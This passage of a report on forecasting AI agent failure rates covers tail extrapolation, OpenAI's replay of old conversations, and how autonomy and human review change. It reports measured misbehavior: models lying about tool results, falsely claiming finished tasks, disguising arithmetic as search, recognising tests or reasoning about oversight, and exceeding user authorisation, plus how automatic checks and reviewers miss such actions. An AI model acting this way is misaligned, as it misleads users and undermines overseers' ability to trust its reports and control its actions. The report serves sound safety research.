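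That activity becomes evidence only if someone records it and notices the failures. Pan and colleagues find that records of AI failures rarely state how much the systems were used, and call for registries that publish the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls. Total usage is most useful for failures that occur independently. A flaw triggered only when a particular service changes may stay hidden through billions of tasks and then affect every user on the same day.

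This evidence also comes from customers, who are exposed to failures while the company collects it. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before self-driving cars are widely released, with rules that regulators revise as they learn more. A company could likewise expand an agent's use in stages. But under Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior, a company that has run a million tasks without a severe failure still has even odds of seeing one in the next million.

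## Forecasting failure rates before a model is released

Expanding an agent's use in stages limits how many people its failures reach, but the company still learns the failure rate only from customers' use. Researchers have developed two ways to forecast the rate before release. One starts from a small test in which nothing went wrong, measures how close the model came to failing on each query, and extrapolates to far more queries. The other runs the new model on old conversations and counts its failures. Both have been tried mainly on chat models, and both depend on future use resembling past use.

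### Extrapolating from near misses

A test usually records only whether a model failed. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance of a bad output the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by repeating the query many times. If only one exact output matters, the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

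The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* exceeds, ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

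The score rises with the probability but spreads out tiny probabilities, and converting it back always gives a number between 0 and 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line far enough into the tail. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve during training, so only testing can show whether the line is straight in practice.

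Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries and sees no bad outputs. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which about one query in 100 reaches, is one in a million. The highest is one in 10,000. A line through these two points (*a* = −5.68, *b* = −19.5) raises the score by 0.41 for every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
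| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The test looks perfectly clean, yet among 100,000 queries the company should expect one that produces the bad output about once in 60 attempts.

The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen elicitation probability. It also gives the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

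1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to 900-fold, and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Converted from the logarithms in which the paper gives them, the average errors were:

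| Quantity forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 19 times | 330 times |

A minority of very bad forecasts account for much of the 47-fold average error. The tail method came within a factor of ten of the worst query's true probability 72% of the time. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. The tail method underestimated this probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

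Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a key word that a useful answer would contain. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set it up for a job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

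The method did worse in an independent test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that were marked as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

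Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. If the true curve bends towards higher scores, the forecast is too low. The other is that the test contains every kind of task that will produce the worst results. Suppose one task in 50,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 2% chance of including one, while a million tasks after release would include about 20. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the other tasks, however well it fits them.

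A better forecasting formula cannot solve this problem if a model's behavior on common tasks carries little information about its behavior on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the forecast line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

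The extrapolation requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. A model that misbehaves on a query once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of never misbehaving in 500 attempts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by making the rare outputs common. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples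 were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

In the same experiments, checking only one answer per request greatly understated how many requests could produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request also changed the chance of a harmful answer, even with no attempt to trick the model. For another small model, one rewording raised that chance from about 5 in a trillion to 1 in 700.

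Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

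### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), estimates failure rates directly. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen before. The researchers then finalize the instructions for an AI grader and count each kind of misbehavior, and the resulting rate is the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast's accuracy.

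The study covers four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. It uses about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study measures failures per reply and doesn't count ordinary mistakes such as a wrong calculation. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

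Forecast and actual rates correlated closely across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. It also reports that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

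The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team examined the real data. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the results, although the model was already in use. Williams and colleagues list the rates for every category, including these:

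| Misbehavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

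In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The rate of this behavior was forecast to fall, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

### Whether replay beats simpler forecasts

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replay did better than this in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. But it was slightly worse on average on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, which penalises forecasts that gave the actual count a low probability. Replay had looked better until they corrected a copying error in the GPT-5.2 rate for made-up facts. Excluding calculator hacking, the two methods would score almost the same.

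Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in the categories where it mattered more, those whose actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It beat last release's rate in 8 of 11 of these categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the change was smaller. Before release, however, a forecaster can see only which rates the replay predicts will change. In the published figures, replay predicted a change of at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories and beat last release's rate in only four of them. A large predicted change was therefore no better than chance as a reason to prefer the replay for this one release.

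The other comparison is with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses the set in its launch reports, and it covers nine kinds of harmful content. Because the prompts are unusually difficult, the researchers had to convert the share of bad replies into a rate for ordinary use, which they did with a line fitted to three earlier models. Replay's forecasts were closer in 6 of the 9 categories. The average difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

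Replay had a clearer advantage in predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three releases, it was right for 12 of the 13 large changes in harmful content, while the hard prompts were right for 7. Half of the hard prompts' misses involved extremist content. No model had produced any on those prompts, so the results could not show a change. With small changes included, replay was right for 20 of 27 changes and the hard prompts for 16.

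To find the source of the errors, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any difference from its real rate must come from the simulation or chance, not from a change in what users ask. Most of the largest errors were of this kind. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it. If so, later forecasts should have fewer extreme errors, but the published results don't yet include a release that tests this.

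A model's failure rate also changes while people are using it. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Changes in what people ask and OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions may each explain part of this. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of several weeks of them.

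### The rarest failures replay can find

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. The limit follows from the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

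New kinds of failure are even harder to forecast, because the audit has to detect them. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and the behavior was fairly common. Their audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. They conclude that any new misbehavior occurs in no more than about one in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a behavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

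Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the skewed sample, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their unsafe model. That would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with failures that arise only when a model gains an ability or tool absent from the old conversations.

### Whether the model recognises a test

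A forecast will be too optimistic if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether the record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they searched for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

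| Measure | Live traffic | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Ordinary tests are easy to spot by their format. The copy's reasoning often mentioned exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out the chatbot.

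The first measure shows what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. Even so, replay has a real advantage here, because the gap between it and ordinary tests is very wide on the measures that apply to both. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant suggested a reason the rates are slightly lower in replay than in live use. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, tend to make models wonder whether they are in a test, and replay without realistic tools may contain fewer of these surprises.

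The second and third measures and several of the misbehavior counts work only if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior. For example, the grader identifies a made-up fact by finding reasoning in which the model indicates that the claim is untrue. If later models reason less openly, the measured rates could fall while the behavior stays the same.

### Replaying work that depends on tools

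A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on the conversation, and a log of it contains that text. An agent's next step also depends on files, websites and databases that may have changed since the log was recorded. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live versions could cause the harm that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They tested this by replaying about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, this time with GPT-5.5, before its internal deployment. The simulator could consult the original session, so that a repeated command would get the same result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the session, look up similar tool calls from other sessions, and read from network services without changing anything.

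To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. This judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. The judge was itself based on GPT-5.4, so another model or a human expert might detect differences that it missed.

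A realistic session could still give the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes the resulting misbehavior rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is encouraging evidence about the simulator, but the model tested had already produced the sessions. The replay method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and such a forecast must be checked separately against the new model's real use.

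The simulator is also least reliable when the new agent acts differently from the original one. If GPT-5.5 runs the same command as GPT-5.4 did, the original log contains the result. If it tries another approach, the simulator has to infer or invent the result, and each later step builds on that response. More capable agents with wider permissions will probably take actions that aren't in the log more often.

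### When future use differs from past use

Public chat data gives one measure of how much a change in use affects forecast accuracy. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series models. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

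This is useful for outside auditors, who don't have OpenAI's logs. They usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and without it the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be chance. The results also suggest that forecasts can still work after two years of change in what people ask a chatbot. But both datasets come from people chatting with a model and reading its replies, so they provide little evidence about agents that work alone.

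Users tend to delegate different work as they come to trust an agent, so greater autonomy changes more than the topics of their requests. Even if a forecast is exactly right for every kind of task in the logs, a new kind that fails more often can push the overall failure rate far above the forecast. A larger sample of old logs would not reduce this error. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

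Even for familiar tasks, a log of supervised work gives the new agent a head start. Each replay covers a single turn and begins from a point that the user and the old model reached together, after any corrections the user made. (Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, which the paper reports only in passing.) An agent that works unattended for hours has to continue from its own uncorrected mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found with running sums that such mistakes can make further ones more likely.

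Tail extrapolation has a similar problem, and it also requires many runs. For an agent, the equivalent of a query is a whole task, so estimating a task's elicitation probability means running it many times. Running 1,000 tasks 10,000 times each would take 10 million runs. Importance sampling could reduce that number, and Angell and colleagues explain how to extend it to several turns, but they tested it only on single replies. It samples from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference from the real one. These corrections multiply over many turns, so small differences between the two models could make the estimate very noisy.

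Schwarzer and Niekum believe they were the first to apply the extrapolation beyond language models. Their agent crosses a simple grid towards a goal while avoiding rare traps. Training it to fail predictably cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and simply training it to perform better helped about as much. They could check the forecast because they could generate as many new grids as they wanted. A company that is about to let an agent act without human approval has no comparable supply of unsupervised tasks, unless it builds realistic simulations or lets the agent attempt some tasks where a mistake would do little damage.

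## What changes when agents are given more autonomy

Companies usually give an agent more autonomy because it has been doing well. When a new model makes fewer mistakes, people give it longer jobs, let it act without asking for approval and check less of its work. If it causes trouble, they may take back some of that autonomy. A forecast that assumes the model improves but its autonomy stays fixed therefore leaves out a change that the improvement tends to cause.

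### Longer tasks

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of four hours. Its owner wants a 90% success rate and so gives it tasks that take a person about 36 minutes. A new model then doubles the horizon to eight hours. The table shows what happens to the same 61 hours of work, measured in human time, depending on how the owner responds:

| | Tasks | Success rate | Failed tasks | Hours of work in failed tasks |
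|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 90% | 10 | 6 |
| New model, same task length | 100 | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| New model, tasks twice as long | 50 | 90% | 5 | 6 |
| New model, tasks four times as long | 25 | 81% | 5 | 12 |

The new model fails about five times, half as often as the old one, no matter how the owner divides the work. But if the tasks are four times as long, each failure spoils much more work, and the success rate is lower than before the upgrade.

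If the hazard is constant, the success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. If both grow at the same pace, success stays at 90% whether the horizon doubles every four months or every four years. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs a record of task lengths as well as the success rate. The effect is weaker, but still present, if the hazard falls during a task. With a Weibull curve and *k* = 0.6, the new model's three success rates would be 93%, 90% and 85%.

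### Fewer checks

In a second example, the tasks stay the same and a new model halves the share with errors, from 5% to 2.5%. The company responds by reviewing less, so the share of errors it catches falls from 90% to 50%. Uncaught errors rise from 0.5% of tasks to 1.25%.

To break even, the company would have to keep catching 80% of errors. The better the original review, the less it can be relaxed. If reviewers used to catch 99% of errors, a drop to 98% would cancel out the benefit of the better model.

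Dropping the review altogether would require cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. If real tasks followed the benchmark trend and horizons doubled every four months, this cut would take about 13 months under a constant hazard and 22 months under the Weibull curve.

The catch rate can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. If a team can check 100 changes a day and its agents' output grows from 100 to 300, two-thirds of the changes go unchecked. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors in the changes they read then catch only 30% of all errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

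### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study is one of the few sources of data on how people respond when agents are given more autonomy. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the tool calls that other companies' software makes through Anthropic's public API. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

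| Measure | Comparison | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | October 2025 to January 2026 | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes |
| Median turn | Same period | about 45 seconds | about 45 seconds |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Under 50 sessions of experience, then 750 | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 10 sessions of experience, then many more | 5% | about 9% |
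| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that much of the growth came from users' increasing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, autonomy can keep rising for some time without better models.

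But the growth was confined to about one turn in a thousand. It partly reversed after mid-January, so a forecast that extended the three-month trend would have been wrong within weeks. The reversal may be partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suspects that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

Experienced users both approved more actions in advance and interrupted more often. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Harder tasks might also explain the extra interruptions. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day, which is not typical use.

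The study doesn't show how many errors users missed or how much harm those errors caused. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell, which suggests that the extra autonomy was justified. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and people who work for an AI developer may supervise its agent unusually well. On the public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude also made this judgment and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

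Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert. Experts therefore delegated more work per prompt, and their sessions also succeeded more often.

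The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average session's work rose by 27%. Mistakes made while running software can immediately affect a live system, so errors may have become more severe even if the error rate fell. The study excludes non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity in which nobody is present to interrupt the agent.

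By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In this mode, users no longer approve actions one by one, and a separate AI model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. A change of default can alter the supervision of a great many agents in one day, and forecasters could not have predicted the date of this one from trends in users' habits.

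### How well people supervise

In the second example, the catch rate falls because the company reviews less. Research on older kinds of automation suggests that it can fall even if the review routine stays the same.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators who monitor automated industrial plants and step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also lose the skill to do so, and in an emergency they need time to work out what state the plant is in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain.

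Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Similarly, as an agent's errors become rarer, its reviewers have less reason to look closely and fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. But Bainbridge argued from earlier experiments and observations of industry, and didn't measure how much worse supervision gets.

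In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has farther to fall. Their evidence is a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated those ranks with performance.

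The average correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Ignoring ties, the more automated of two conditions did better about three times in four in normal use, and worse about two times in three after a breakdown. The correlation after a breakdown reached −0.90 when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as agents do, but that figure comes from only two experiments.

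Because the meta-analysis used ranks, it shows the direction of the effect but not how many more failures to expect. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and in five of those, performance got worse with more automation. Most of the 18 used students as operators. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to take over. An AI agent often carries on after a mistake, so its supervisor first has to notice the mistake.

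Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of it. The disagreement goes beyond one experiment, because Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from simple systems can predict performance in complex ones at all. A presentation hosted by NASA accepts the trade-off but holds that designers can reduce it by making the automation's behavior easier to see. The direction seems plausible for agents, then, but this literature can't supply a number for the catch rate. (The same concern arises with drivers who supervise partly automated cars.)

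Before changing the default, Anthropic tested how well people supervise a coding agent. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits Bainbridge's account of attention. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

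Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may therefore supervise better when they make a few important decisions than when they make hundreds of routine ones.

Adding the human check to the automatic one would have helped very little. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6% of the commands, slightly less than the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent.

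Anthropic sells the product and ran the study, and the testers worked in an environment where a bad command could not hurt them. An engineer protecting a company's own database would probably refuse more often. Still, a company that relies on permission prompts shouldn't assume a catch rate of 90% without measuring it.

### Permissions and irreversible actions

Wider permissions can make failures more severe even if the tasks don't get longer. If a company lets an agent send refunds that it previously only drafted, the tasks and the error rate stay the same, but a mistake that a clerk used to fix in a few minutes now costs the company the refund.

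In Anthropic's February study, Claude scored groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 on how independently the agent seemed to be acting and how much harm a mistake could do. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. Some of the riskiest calls probably came from tests, and Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons. Still, using autonomy alone to judge potential harm would rank these two jobs in the wrong order.

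Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of nearly a million calls that is about 8,000. If such calls were spread evenly, an agent that makes 100 calls per task would take an irreversible action in more than half of its tasks. They probably cluster in particular products, so a forecaster should count irreversible calls separately and estimate failures per irreversible action as well as per task.

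Claude Code's auto mode already checks some actions and not others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because the user can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go to an automatic check, which has rules against irreversible deletions, sending data outside the company and bypassing reviews. The check is meant to stop cases like one in which a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The request was short and simple, but the job might have belonged to someone else.

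In an early evaluation, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

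### How harm can fall as autonomy grows

The drop in the catch rate from 90% to 50% in the second example is an assumption, and companies can prevent such a drop. If the approval prompts they remove caught few dangerous actions, replacing them with a good automatic check could raise the catch rate even though people approve fewer actions. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

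Some evidence for this comes from real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, an AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the failure rate of either mode.

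The automatic check looks for dangerous actions, so it wouldn't catch a wrong figure in a report or a subtle bug in a program. Companies depend on tests, later review and the agent's own requests for help to catch those errors. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

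Companies can also reduce the severity of failures by making them easier to undo. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of current coding tools that do this, including checkpoints, separate working copies of the code for each agent, and sandboxes (isolated environments). At the paper's highest level of autonomy, agents work through a queue of tasks and people step in only when something fails.

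In the second example, suppose that an uncaught failure costs $50 on average. Expected harm then rises from 25 cents to 62.5 cents per task when the company lightens its review. If the company can now reverse 70% of the uncaught failures at a cost of $5 each, the average cost per uncaught failure drops to $18.50. Expected harm falls to about 23 cents per task, slightly less than before the company lightened its review, even though more failures go uncaught.

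This works only if the reversible failures are representative of all failures. Suppose instead that nine in ten failures cost $10 and the tenth costs $410, which also averages $50. If rollback eliminates the cost of the $10 failures but not the $410 ones, the average falls only to $41, and expected harm is 51 cents per task, twice the original figure. Rollback also requires someone to notice the failure before other work depends on it.

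Gradual delegation can also produce evidence that ordinary records lack. A company could randomly assign some tasks to lighter review, then audit every task in both groups. In the second example, 0.25% of the new model's tasks would have an uncaught error under the old review and 1.25% under the lighter one. With about 1,500 tasks under each, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Since the model is the same in both groups, the result would measure the effect of autonomy alone. The audits would have to be thorough, and the company would need far more tasks to detect a difference in rare, severe failures.

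### When companies take autonomy back

Companies don't always respond to better models by granting more autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that let some changes to live systems go through on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

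This is weak evidence that companies are withdrawing autonomy. The two surveys were only a month apart and used separate groups of volunteers, with 140 respondents in August. More of the August group made final purchasing decisions, but the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. The headline figure includes both companies that already allowed some unreviewed changes (32% in August) and those working towards it (24%), so part of the fall may come from companies that dropped a plan without withdrawing any permission.

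The survey doesn't show why the answers changed. One possible reason is that automated tests had missed problems. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that customers saw.

If companies add review after a run of failures, uncaught failures will fall even if the models haven't improved. A forecast based on data from that period will underestimate uncaught failures once the companies cut back on review.

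## Failure trends in software and aircraft

Engineers have extrapolated failure rates since the 1960s, first for aircraft parts and later for software. This was easier than forecasting agent reliability because their systems usually did the same job from one year to the next. Even so, their formulas have predicted poorly beyond the near future. The rate of fatal accidents on airline flights has still fallen for decades, though one recent aircraft was an exception.

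### Reliability growth models

A reliability growth model is a formula for how failures accumulate while engineers test a system and fix what goes wrong. In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane plotted total failures against total test hours on logarithmic scales for aircraft components under development, and the points lay close to a straight line. His data covered five types of system, including generators and a jet engine, according to SaRS, a British society of reliability engineers.

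A straight line on those scales is a power law. If *N*(*T*) is the expected number of failures in the first *T* hours, then

*N*(*T*) = μ*T*ᵝ

and the failure rate at that point is

λ(*T*) = μβ*T*ᵝ⁻¹

The rate is constant when β is 1 and falls when β is below 1. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, explains that the first fixes help most because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Larry Crow later turned Duane's observation into a statistical model, Crow-AMSAA, which the Council describes as the industry standard in defence purchasing.

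Software engineers distinguish a fault, which is a mistake in the code, from a failure, which is what happens when someone runs into it. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, compare nine models, including these two:
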